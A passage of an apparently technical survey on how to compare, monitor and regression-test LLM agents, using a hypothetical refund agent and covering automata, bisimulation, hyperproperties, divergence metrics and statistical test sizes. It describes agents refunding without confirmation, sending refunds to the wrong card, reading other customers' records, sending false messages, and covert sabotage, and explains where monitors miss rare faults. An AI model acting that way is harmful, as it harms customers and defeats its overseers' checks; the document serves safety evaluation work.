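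But the automaton also accepts a run that calls get_order, request_confirmation and issue_refund without reading the policy, which no run in the log did. Since a state depends only on the latest label, the automaton can combine the beginning of run A, which starts with get_order, with the end of run C, which goes from get_order to request_confirmation. The automaton also describes what agents usually do rather than what they are allowed to do, so it would accept run D if the log included several runs like it.

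The labels determine which events the automaton can distinguish. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, Cho and colleagues describe two versions. The role-level version labels messages by sender and type, such as a tool call or text from the agent, and has 6 states. The tool-level version also distinguishes between tools and has 18 states. The role-level version treats looking up a reservation and cancelling it as the same event, so it is of little use for checking what an agent did for a customer.

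Replay fitness was at least 0.999 at every level of detail the researchers tested, so it gives no reason to prefer either version. Predicting which runs will fail is more informative. The researchers measure this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. On all three sets of τ² tasks, the more detailed labels scored 0.05 to 0.20 higher than labels that recorded only the sender.

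Even the tool-level version can miss run D, because τ² runs record each tool's result as a separate message and all results have the same label. The automaton is therefore in the same state after any result, whichever tool produced it. Given many runs like A, it can go from get_policy to a result and then to issue_refund, because other refunds also followed a result, so it accepts run D even though no run in the log issued a refund before asking.

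Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from the runs of four models, and it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behavior more than the model does. If the automaton allows tools in almost any order, though, it would probably accept runs from most models. It did reject at least 99.9 per cent of runs whose steps had been shuffled, but shuffling also separates tool calls from their results, which is enough to cause a rejection. A better test would reorder the calls and keep each result with its call.

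Fitness was also no better than chance at predicting failure, with an AUROC of about 0.5. A classifier did much better using features of what happened in each state, such as how often a run visited the state, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the telecom tasks and 0.89 on ATBench, whose labels mark runs as safe or unsafe. However, the classifier needed labeled unsafe runs to learn from. Message lengths and error counts may also identify many unsafe runs in one benchmark without showing which rule a run broke.

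### Do features chosen for success keep safety differences?

*Divergent Paths* learns its features instead of choosing them. An embedding model turns each action and observation into a vector, and a small neural network combines these into one vector for the whole run. Training moves the vectors of a task's successful runs close together and away from those of failed runs. For a new task, the system averages the vectors of a few labeled successes and, separately, a few labeled failures, then checks which average a new run is closer to. *Divergent Paths* reports an AUROC of up to 0.95 on tasks the network was not trained on.

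There is little reason to expect such a description to preserve safety properties. If the success check reads only the shop's database, runs D, F and G all count as successes, and training pushes their descriptions toward A's. The network could meet its training objective perfectly by giving every success one description and every failure another, in which case the descriptions would record only the outcome. A real network may keep some other differences, but nothing in its training rewards it for keeping them.

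Two details of the method make this worse for some faults. The network ignores the order of steps, so if runs A and D contained the same actions and observations in a different order, their descriptions would be identical. The researchers also discarded tasks in which every run succeeded or every run failed. That makes sense for predicting success, but if all the runs of a task succeed and some of them break a rule, none of them is used.

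A description trained on success should catch some unsafe runs, because unsafe runs often fail too, as run E does. Comparing outcomes already catches those failures, so the learned description would improve safety checks only if it separated harmful successes from harmless ones. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to pick out rule-breaking runs among the successes, using only the learned descriptions.

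The problem lies more in the labels than in the method. Cho and colleagues also tried merging labels according to how well they predicted a run's result. On ATBench, where the result is "safe" or "unsafe", this raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.70. If the result were "success" or "failure" instead, the same procedure could merge two actions that differ in safety but are equally likely to lead to success.

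Choosing features for another purpose can also remove safety differences. Zhao and colleagues wanted features that describe a model's general character, such as how much it plans. They started with 318 and kept the 79 that were stable across runs, consistent across tasks and different between models. A feature driven by only a few runs fails the stability test. That is sensible for describing character, but it would exclude a feature that captures a rare habit of reading other customers' orders.

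### Rare faults, shared faults and lost details

The other methods also tend to lose rare behavior. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behavior that appears in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The automaton drops most transitions that occurred only once. *Divergent Paths* puts every step that fits no cluster into a single "outlier" state, so unusual steps get the same description even if they are unrelated.

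This limit follows from Hodoscope's density formula. Over any area of the map, the total difference is the share of a group's actions that fall there minus the average share for the other groups. If one in 10,000 of a group's actions is a refund to the wrong card, those refunds add at most 0.01 percentage points to the difference, which random variation can easily hide. Checking the card on every refund would find the wrong ones however rare they were.

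The same subtraction hides faults that all groups share. If all 15 models had copied code from the version history equally often, the difference would have been about zero for each of them. Comparing different groups can help, as when ImpossibleBench compared one model's runs on impossible tasks with its runs on ordinary ones. But no comparison will reveal misbehavior that is equally common in every group a tester thinks to compare.

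Hodoscope can also miss a difference because its summaries leave it out before the comparison starts. The researchers refined the summary instructions on 19 ordinary programming actions, where names and file contents are mostly noise, but those details matter in the refund task. The refund calls in runs A and E might both become "Issued a refund to the customer". The instructions also exclude what a successful call returned, so the summary of the extra read in run F would probably not mention whose order it was. Run G's false message would not appear, because Hodoscope summarizes only tool calls. A reviewer can still open the original calls, but has no reason to pick one refund among thousands with the same summary.

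A shop could change the instructions so that summaries include the card and each record's owner. Full card numbers would scatter harmless refunds across the map, so the summarizer should instead state whether the refund went to the card used for the purchase. But the summarizer receives only one action and its result at a time, so the shop would also have to give it the earlier steps.

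## Program equivalence: the same run versus the same agent

A shop that replaces its refund agent wants to know how the new agent will treat future customers. Comparing finished runs only shows whether the agents behaved the same in those runs. The customer agreed in run A, so that run could come from an agent that waits for the customer's agreement or from one that would have paid whatever the customer answered. A single agent can also produce run A one day and run C the next without having changed.

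Computer scientists have long studied when two programs count as equivalent. Their definitions compare whole systems, each of which can produce many runs. The definitions differ in what an observer may do to tell two systems apart. Using any of them still requires choosing an abstraction, because someone has to decide which actions the observer can see.

### The same results in every setting

Two programs are input-output equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Two sorting programs that use different methods can be equivalent. For the refund agent, the input might be the customer's request and the starting database, and the output might be the final database and the closing message. But the customer also replies partway through the run, and the reply depends on what the agent asked, so the input would have to include how the customer would answer every possible question.

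A context is a larger program with a gap in it. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if filling the gap with either one gives the same observable result in every context, so a programmer can replace one with the other anywhere. An agent's context would include its customers, its tools, the documents it reads and any other agents it deals with. *PACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to the skills and tool descriptions that people add to agents. The security of such an addition depends on the whole family of behaviors it produces across contexts, and no audit can list them all.

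For ordinary programs, researchers can sometimes prove contextual equivalence, because a programming language has exact rules and one proof can cover every context. Nobody has comparable rules for what a language model will write. The definition is also too strict for agents, because a customer asking for a poem counts as a context, and almost any two models would write different poems. A shop therefore has to limit the contexts it considers, for example to customers with questions about orders, and the observations it compares, for example to effects on money, records and claims.

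### Two agents with the same runs

In van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, two systems are trace equivalent if they can produce the same set of action sequences, including unfinished ones. The standard example of what this misses is

a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c,

where the dot means "then" and the plus sign means a choice. The system a.(b + c) does a and only then takes either b or c. The system a.b + a.c chooses at the start between "a then b" and "a then c". Both can produce the sequences a, ab and ac, and nothing longer.

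In the refund task, let a be the confirmation request, b the refund and c closing the case without a refund. A responsive agent asks, then refunds if the customer says yes and closes the case if the customer says no. A committed agent chooses between b and c before asking, then ignores the answer. If the description includes the agent's calls but not the customer's answers, both agents produce the same two complete sequences, ab and ac. But the committed agent can issue the refund even after the customer says no, which the responsive agent never does.

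Van Glabbeek separates such systems by imagining an observer who can block any action with a switch. If the observer lets the system do a and then blocks c, a.(b + c) can always continue with b, but a.b + a.c sometimes gets stuck because its first step can lead to a state where only c is possible. Two systems are failure equivalent if they can get stuck in the same ways after the same sequences of actions, so these two are not.

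The customer's reply is only partly like a switch. A switch prevents an action, but an agent that hears "no" can still pay the refund unless the harness blocks the call. This makes the fault more harmful but also easier to detect. If the description includes the customer's answers, the committed agent will sometimes produce "asks, customer refuses, refunds", which the responsive agent never does. Comparing sets of runs is then enough to tell the two agents apart, provided that some customers refuse. In runs A to G every customer agrees, so the two agents would look the same.

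### Bisimulation and the spectrum

Bisimulation compares systems state by state. It requires a relation R between states such that, whenever p R q,

- if p can do an action and reach p′, then q can do the same action and reach some q′ with p′ R q′, and
- if q can do an action and reach q′, then p can do the same action and reach some p′ with p′ R q′.

Two systems are bisimilar if some such relation pairs their starting states. The responsive and committed agents are not bisimilar. After asking, the committed agent may only be able to refund, while the responsive agent can either refund or close the case. The committed agent then can't match the responsive agent's step of closing the case. Simulation checks only one direction. The responsive agent can copy every step of the committed agent, but the committed agent can't copy every step of the responsive agent.

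Van Glabbeek arranged eleven equivalences by fineness, with trace equivalence the coarsest and bisimulation the finest. These are five of them:

| Equivalence | What the observer can do | Separates the responsive and committed agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Watch the actions | No |
| Completed trace | Also notice when the system has finished | No |
| Failure | Also block actions | Yes |
| Simulation | Copy the system in mid-run and watch each copy | Yes |
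| Bisimulation | Copy the system and explore every way it could continue | Yes |

Failure equivalence and simulation equivalence each separate systems that the other treats as equivalent, so the equivalences in the chart can't all be ranked in a single order. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) starts from an expanded chart with 14 equivalences and cites the common view that no single definition is the right one. The choice depends partly on what tools the observer has.

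The main objection to bisimulation is that it draws distinctions that an observer can test only with extraordinary abilities, such as copying a system in mid-run. Van Glabbeek and Weijland (1996) acknowledge in *Branching Time and Abstraction* that such abilities are needed. For agents, copying is often easy. A tester can save the conversation and the environment just after the agent asks the customer for confirmation, make several copies, and answer "yes" in some and "no" in others. If the agent pays equally often in both groups, the customer's answer probably has no influence on whether it pays.

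The copy must include all the text the agent would read at its next step, because a language model normally carries nothing else from one step to the next. If the agent has already made a decision, it must have recorded it in that text, perhaps in its reasoning or a plan. A copy without that record might make the decision again and appear responsive even if the original would not be.

Checking bisimulation exactly is much harder. A program can do it for a system with a small, fixed set of states by comparing the states in pairs. An agent's state includes the whole conversation, which keeps growing, so the agent almost never returns to an earlier state. Testers can copy and explore only some of the branches.

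### Silent steps

Agents do many things that an observer may want to ignore, such as reasoning or retrying a failed connection. In process theory, these ignored steps are called silent and written τ. The simplest way to handle them is to delete them from every sequence, but this can hide a decision. *Behavioural abstraction* (Barbosa, 2015) notes that a silent step has an observable effect only if it determines a choice. For example, if an agent's reasoning settles on a refund before the customer answers, the observer sees nothing happen, but the customer's answer can no longer change the outcome.

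Weak bisimulation lets a system match a visible action by doing the same action with any number of silent steps before or after it. Van Glabbeek and Weijland show that this loses some of the timing of choices. Their example compares

a.(τ.b + c) and a.(τ.b + c) + a.b.

With the same meanings as before, a.(τ.b + c) is a patient agent. After it asks, it can still close the case, or it can silently settle on the refund and then pay. The other formula is a hasty agent. It can do everything the patient agent does, but sometimes it has already settled on paying when it asks. Weak bisimulation treats the two as the same because the patient agent can match the hasty one by asking and then silently settling right away. But every run of the patient agent includes a moment after the question when it can still close the case, and some runs of the hasty agent don't, so weak bisimulation does not preserve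 this property.

Branching bisimulation does. If p takes a step α to p′, then q can match it in two ways. If α is silent and p′ is still equivalent to q, q may stay where it is. Otherwise, q may take silent steps to a state q′ that is still equivalent to p, and then take α to a state equivalent to p′. None of the silent steps before α can remove an option, because q′ would then no longer be equivalent to p. The patient agent therefore can't match asking with the refund already settled.

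Preserving more branching can also cause false alarms. *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum* describes a program that computes a value, A or B, and then prints a heading and the value. A compiler speeds it up by printing the heading while the computation is still running. Even weak bisimulation distinguishes the two versions, because in the faster one the value may still be undecided when the heading appears. Nobody reading the output would care about this difference. Similarly, it hardly matters whether an agent writes "I'm looking into this" before or after choosing which record to open. But the timing of a choice does matter for safety if someone, such as the customer, should still be able to influence it.

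Which of an agent's steps can count as silent depends on the property:

- Reasoning has no direct effect on the customer, so it can be silent as long as the comparison still detects when it settles a choice.
- Reading a record can be silent when a tester checks for confirmation, but not when an auditor checks privacy, because the fault in run F is a read.
- A web search changes nothing in the shop's database, but it sends text to another company and may reveal personal details.
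- Shortening a long conversation looks like housekeeping, but if the harness drops the customer's "no", the agent may go on to pay.

The conclusion of *Branching Time and Abstraction* recommends branching bisimulation for applications where people haven't settled what exactly is observable. Agents are such an application, but the theory does not count the resources that silent steps use. An agent has limited time, money and context, so a dozen lookups that the comparison ignores can use up its allowed turns or push the refund policy out of its context window.

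### Properties no single run can show

Each of the four properties of the refund task is true or false of a single run, and an agent has the property if all its runs do. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study properties of the whole set of a system's runs, which they call hyperproperties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives information flow, knowledge and robustness as examples of requirements that cannot be judged from individual runs.

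Secrecy is the classic case. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) states a standard version, called noninterference, as a condition on any two runs r and s:

public inputs of r = public inputs of s implies public outputs of r = public outputs of s.

Suppose the shop keeps a private fraud score for each customer, and the agent must not reveal it. In one run, the agent tells a customer that a refund will take ten days. That could be the normal delay or a reaction to a high score, and the run alone may not show which. A tester needs a second run with the same conversation and a different score. If the agent is deterministic, a different reply proves that it leaks information about the score.

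Equal treatment has the same form. It requires that two customers whose cases match on every relevant fact get the same decision, even if their names or accents differ. Each customer may get a polite, well-explained answer, so only comparing the two cases shows that one customer was treated worse. Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and carelessly including one such as the customer's postcode can allow discrimination.

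Clarkson and Schneider call a property k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. Simple forms of secrecy need two. Their example for larger k is a secret split into k parts, which a system must never all reveal across its runs. An agent that gives away one digit of a card number per conversation could break such a rule without any one conversation looking serious. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, similarly describe misuse campaigns and covert sabotage that auditors may detect only by reading several runs together. The logs may already contain the evidence in those cases, but to test secrecy, the tester usually has to create the matching run, because real customers rarely differ only in their fraud score.

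Even if an old agent could have produced every run of a new agent, the new agent may violate a hyperproperty that the old one satisfied. Checking that the old agent could have produced each run is enough for a property of single runs, because if every run of the old agent was safe, so is any selection of them. But Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, chosen at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever h is, so it satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on h. A version that always outputs h produces only runs that the original could have produced, yet it reveals the secret every time. Similarly, if the old agent offers customers cash or store credit at random, a new agent could pass this check while offering cash to customers with local names and credit to everyone else.

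Even the original system in that example leaks some information about the secret. If it picks each of its three options equally often, its output equals h two thirds of the time, so an observer who sees one output can guess the secret better than chance. A rule that considers only which outputs are possible does not detect this leak. *PACE* uses a probabilistic version of noninterference, in which changing only the secret must not change the distribution of outputs by more than a small tolerance.

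Randomness also makes violations harder to prove, because two replies may differ by chance. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that a single run can't certify a two-run property, and that when a system is random and its possible responses overlap, any fixed number of runs leaves some risk of error.

### From equivalence to distance

Trace equivalence has another problem with random agents. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens, almost any text is a possible run of almost any agent, so all agents are nearly trace equivalent. The difference between them is how likely each run is, and van Glabbeek's chart leaves out probabilities.

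Requiring equal probabilities would be too strict, since an agent that makes a mistake in 1.0 per cent of cases would differ from one that makes it in 1.1 per cent. A bisimulation metric measures how far apart two states are instead. For states s and t under a fixed policy, it solves

d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ W(P_s, P_t),

where R is the immediate reward, P_s is the distribution of the next state after s, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. W is the Kantorovich distance. It pairs the possible next states of s with those of t so as to make the average distance between partners as small as possible. That distance is again measured by d, which makes the definition recursive. States at distance 0 are bisimilar.

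Suppose that after the customer agrees, the old agent pays the refund with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.8, and each otherwise closes the case. A paid refund earns a reward of 1 and a closed case earns 0. The run then ends, so those two states are at distance 1. The best pairing matches all but 0.1 of the probability, so W is 0.1. With γ = 0.8, the agents are 0.08 apart.

As with state abstraction, which differences count depends on the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on which card an agent uses, two agents that differ only in how often they use the wrong card are at distance 0.

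### Recursive semantic divergence

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, replace the reward with a comparison of what the agent does. A language model judges two actions, which can be messages or tool calls. The distance is 0 if each entails the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The total disagreement between two runs is

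D = d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …,

where dₜ is the distance between the actions at step t. Recursive semantic divergence (RSD), written U(s, s), is the average of D over pairs of independent runs that start from the same state s. Equivalently, it is the average disagreement at the next step plus γ times the divergence from the states that follow.

Unlike a bisimulation metric, RSD can put an agent at a positive distance from itself. The Kantorovich distance uses the best pairing of possible futures, which is a perfect match when the distributions are identical, whereas RSD pairs futures at random. If an agent pays with probability 0.9 and closes the case with probability 0.1, two independent runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, and that step contributes 0.18. RSD therefore measures how consistent one agent is, not whether two agents are equivalent, because two identical but erratic agents would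 also score high.

Pairing actions by position causes a familiar problem. Abichandani and colleagues describe two runs that book a hotel and a flight in opposite orders, and the judge counts a contradiction at both steps. Here is how far each run of the refund task would be from run A, with their γ of 0.8, if every mismatched step counted as a contradiction:

| Run | Disagreement with A |
|---|---|
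| B (different words) | 0 |
| C (harmless swap) | 1.80 |
| D (refund before confirmation) | 1.15 |
| E (wrong card) | 0.51 |
| F (extra read) | 0.41 to 3.36, depending on when it happens |
| G (false message) | 0.41 |

The measure handles rewording well, but it puts the harmless swap further from A than runs D, E and G are. Discounting makes this worse. It helps predict how far two runs will drift apart, but it gives little weight to a serious fault at the end of a run.

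A low score guarantees some consistency. The probability that D reaches a value δ is at most U/δ. If U is below 0.25, one class of equivalent actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U at the next step, because actions from different classes are at least 0.5 apart and choosing often from different classes would raise U. At U = 0.1, two independent actions contradict each other at most 10 per cent of the time, and one class accounts for at least 80 per cent of the agent's choices. The guarantee does not show that this class is safe, and the other choices, up to 20 per cent, could include harmful actions.

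In practice, a neural network estimates the score from the conversation so far, and the guarantee for this estimate is much weaker. The estimate's error is at most five times the sum of two worst-case errors, one of which is the judge's. In a check of 1,602 pairs of identical tool calls, the judge, GPT-4.1, labeled 2.3 per cent as contradictions. The judge's worst-case error is therefore 1, which makes the bound at least 5, the highest possible score. Typical errors may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't establish that.

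Abichandani and colleagues also used RSD to train small Qwen models, rewarding them for low divergence. They ran each model eight times on each task, using airline tasks from τ²-bench and general tool-use tasks from ToolSandbox. The table shows how much the models' progress varied between runs before and after training, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | ToolSandbox | τ²-bench |
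|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 → 0.44 | 1.32 → 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.36 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

Variation fell in seven of the eight settings, and the models' average final progress rose in all eight. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B on τ²-bench. On one task, its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The model failed more consistently, but the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose because the mean fell by a larger proportion.

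These figures measure variation in progress, so they don't show whether the agents' actions became more alike. The researchers also compared the actions directly for the two Qwen-2.5-7B settings, and divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. The Qwen-2.5 models were tested on only eight tasks per benchmark, so the results suggest that the method can work but don't show how reliably.

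### Comparing agents without running them

*Agent Behavior Maps* compares different agents without running each one in the environment. The researchers collect reference runs and give every agent the same recorded histories. At each step, they measure the probability the agent assigns to the recorded action. Agents that assign similar probabilities to these actions appear close together on the map.

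The quantity they want to estimate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' distributions of runs:

K(i, j) = average over runs r of agent i of log(Pᵢ(r)/Pⱼ(r)).

K measures how much two agents differ in the probabilities they give to runs. It is 0 if every run is as likely under one agent as under the other. Both agents face the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities remain. For each agent, the researchers take the logarithm of the probability of every recorded action and subtract the agent's average. For agents that are nearly alike, K is approximately (T/2)D², where T is the average number of steps in a run and D² is the mean squared difference between the two agents' values.

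To test this, they ran eight models on 988 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and had each model score the others' runs. The map's estimates ranked the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as the directly measured divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but they were typically 7.5 times too large. The map is therefore better for finding which agents are similar than for measuring how different two agents are.

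The researchers then placed 100 open-weight models on a map made from 500 reference runs by two of the models. A model's neighbors on the map predicted its success rate on new ALFWorld tasks with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. Neighbors also had more similar action sequences than average, by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for models with similar success rates. In ALFWorld, then, the map captured more than how good the models were. On three other benchmarks, it was roughly as good as success rates at finding models that act alike. The comparison used only one run per task, so chance variation within each model probably affects the results.

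A map can also help estimate the effect of changing the harness. On τ-bench, the researchers measured how far each added component, such as a planning step, moved an agent on the map. Adding two of these movements predicted the direction of the change from using both components well, with a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.81 on a set of programming tasks and 0.63 on ALFWorld. A developer could use such predictions to choose which combinations to test first, but the predictions are too rough to replace the tests.

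The biggest limitation for safety is that the map covers only situations in the reference runs. If no reference customer ever refuses a refund, the map can place the responsive agent and an agent that always pays at the same point. The method also needs the probability of each recorded action, which the companies behind many closed models don't provide.

A rare fault may have little effect on the comparison even in a situation the reference runs cover. Suppose one agent sends a refund to the wrong card once in 100 cases and another once in a million, and every refund in the reference runs went to the right card. The agents assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999999 to the correct call. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by only 0.01, although the first agent makes the mistake 10,000 times as often.

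## Regression testing: comparing two versions of an agent

Comparing one run of the old version with one run of the new version on the same task is the simplest way to check an updated agent for regressions, but it is unreliable. The runs can differ when nothing has changed, or match even though the new version is worse.

Suppose the old version makes an unsafe refund in 1 per cent of its runs and the new version in 3 per cent. If a tester runs each version once, both runs are safe 96 per cent of the time and the tester sees no problem. When exactly one run is unsafe, about a quarter of the time it is the old version's, which makes the update look like an improvement.

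Running each version once on many tasks gives a better estimate, but it is still noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run failed the task and the second solved it. Scores can vary even more on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one agent on the same task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the environment started from the same state each time.

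*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that attempting every task once under the same surrounding conditions amounts to a single run. A statistically significant difference between two such runs may therefore come from those conditions rather than the agents.

The tester is comparing two probability distributions. For an abstraction f and a fixed set of tasks, let P_old(d) be the probability that a run of the old version has description d, and define P_new(d) the same way for the new version. The versions behave the same under f if these probabilities are equal for every d. A regression test usually checks something narrower, such as whether unsafe descriptions have become more likely. Since the tester sees only samples, more runs can narrow the range of plausible differences but can never prove that the distributions are equal.

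### Tests against a stored run

Many teams store one good run and compare each new version with it, using matching modes like those in the test libraries. But the stored run is also only one sample of the old agent's behavior. If the old agent looks up the policy before the order in half its runs, a strict comparison with the stored run fails half the time even if the agent hasn't changed.

These false alarms add up across a test suite. If an unchanged agent matches its stored run 95 per cent of the time on each of 50 tasks, all 50 will match in only about 8 per cent of test rounds (0.95⁵⁰). A tester should therefore first run the old version several times against its own stored runs to learn how often the test fails when nothing has changed.

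*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) avoids this randomness by replacing the model with a mock, which returns replies that the tester wrote in advance. The test then checks the log, for example to confirm that the agent called the right tool. This kind of test is cheap to run and repeatable, and it can catch mistakes in the code around the model. It can't catch a regression caused by a new model or prompt, because the mock gives the same replies whichever model or prompt the shop uses.

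### Replaying part of a run

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes the fixed replies from a real run and lets the tester choose which parts to run again. The system records every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. In a full replay, every point returns its recorded output. In a cut-point replay, some points return their recorded outputs while others run new code.

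The researchers built six small agents, each with a recorded failure and a guard that prevents it:

| Failure | What went wrong | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent used the order number as the amount | A cap on refunds |
| Invoice | The agent sent the wrong currency | A currency check |
| Trade | The agent read a dollar amount as a number of shares | A cap on the trade's value |
| Email | The agent wrote to too many people | A list of permitted recipients |
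| Payout | An attacker substituted another account | An account check |
| Deletion | The agent removed a production file | A check before deletion |

In the trade case, a request for about $1,000 led to a sale worth about $190,000. To test the guard in the tool's new code, Chronicle returns the model's recorded first reply, so the faulty order reaches the tool again. The new code then runs, and the test checks whether it blocks the sale.

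For all six failures, the test failed on the unguarded code and passed on both the guarded code and a harmless edit. A comparison test that took every output from the record failed on all three versions, because it returned the recorded unsafe result without running the tool.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them. None of the other 141 changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and 31 altered details such as a status label.

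The 110 changes show how narrow each test is. Suppose someone raises the refund cap from $500 to $1,000. The tool still rejects a recorded attempt to refund $1,001, so the test passes, even though the tool would now allow a mistaken refund of $900. The results come from simulated models, and the researchers wrote the failures, guards and tests together, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how many regressions it would catch in a real shop.

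Chronicle raises an error if the new code reaches a recorded point more or fewer times than before, but not if it reaches the same points in a different order, so order needs a separate check. If both steps came from the record, Chronicle's check would miss a change that moved the refund ahead of the confirmation, as in run D.

A tester could apply the same idea to a new model by keeping the recorded conversation up to some point and sampling the model's next step many times. This would estimate how the new version acts in that situation without requiring complete runs. However, the old version produced the conversation, and the new one might rarely reach the same situation.

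### How many runs a comparison needs

To estimate how often each version is unsafe, the tester needs many complete runs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates of unsafe runs. A standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z₁ sets the rate of false alarms and z₂ sets the power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. For a rise from 1 to 3 per cent,

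n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 770.

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 200 runs per version. Detecting a rise in the rate of unsafe runs from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent takes about 7,800 per version. With that many, the tester would expect about 8 unsafe runs from the old version and 23 from the new one. A test suite large enough to detect a drop in ability can therefore easily be too small to detect an increase in unsafe behaviour.

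Testers often see no unsafe runs. If the true rate of unsafe runs is p, the probability of 300 safe runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent. For n safe runs, the bound is approximately 3/n. A shop that makes 100,000 refunds a month could pass this test and still make up to about 1,000 unsafe ones.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations the agent will face. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets in 40 scenarios, each with two wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violation in 80 runs. They treat the 40 scenarios, not the 80 runs, as the independent units, so their 95 per cent interval for its violation rate extends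 to 8.81 per cent. Similarly, 300 runs of the refund task provide little evidence about how the agent handles exchanges.

Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of violations rose in four model families and fell in five, which is good evidence that newer models are not always safer. The evidence about any single family is weaker because, with 80 independent runs per model and rates near 30 per cent, a difference must be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant.

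### AgentAssay

Running hundreds of trials after every update is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines several methods for reducing the cost and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there is too little evidence to pass or fail a version.

Suppose the shop requires a success rate of at least 85 per cent. AgentAssay calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above 85 per cent and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If 90 per cent of runs succeed, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200. When comparing two versions, AgentAssay counts a non-significant difference as a pass only if the test had enough power. For a release decision, an inconclusive result goes to a person.

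A sequential test saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 to a running total, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693. With a 5 per cent risk of wrongly failing the agent and a 10 per cent risk of wrongly passing it, the agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure raises the number of successes needed by about six.

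AgentAssay's third method turns each run into a behavioral fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers for features such as how often the agent used each tool, how long the run was, what it cost and whether the agent recovered from errors. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. This can reveal changes that don't affect the success rate, such as a switch to a slower series of tools.

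The fingerprint is also an abstraction, and a poor one for the refund task. It ignores the order of calls and their arguments, so it cannot distinguish run A from run D or E. The extra read in run F would change the fingerprint, but so would a harmless difference in the length of the closing message.

Bhardwaj compared the methods on simple shopping, support and programming tasks, using four models:

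| Method | New runs per check | Cost saved | Reported detection power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | None | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

These results don't show that AgentAssay detects regressions, because Bhardwaj had not introduced any. Every agent succeeded in every run, so there was no drop in success for the first two methods to detect. The fingerprint tests flagged changes in behavior, but without a known change to compare against, nobody can tell whether these were correct detections or false alarms. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation.

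The perfect success rate also explains why the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time. In the example above, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would need a little over 50 runs on average. The baseline of 100 runs is about right for testing one version against a fixed threshold, but too few for a fair comparison of two versions. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent with 90 per cent power takes about 215 runs of each version.

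The 100 per cent saving is the least convincing, because the full system made no new runs. Bhardwaj himself proves that stored runs are not enough to detect a regression, since a new version has none yet. Reusing the old version's runs is still worthwhile because it roughly halves the cost of a comparison.

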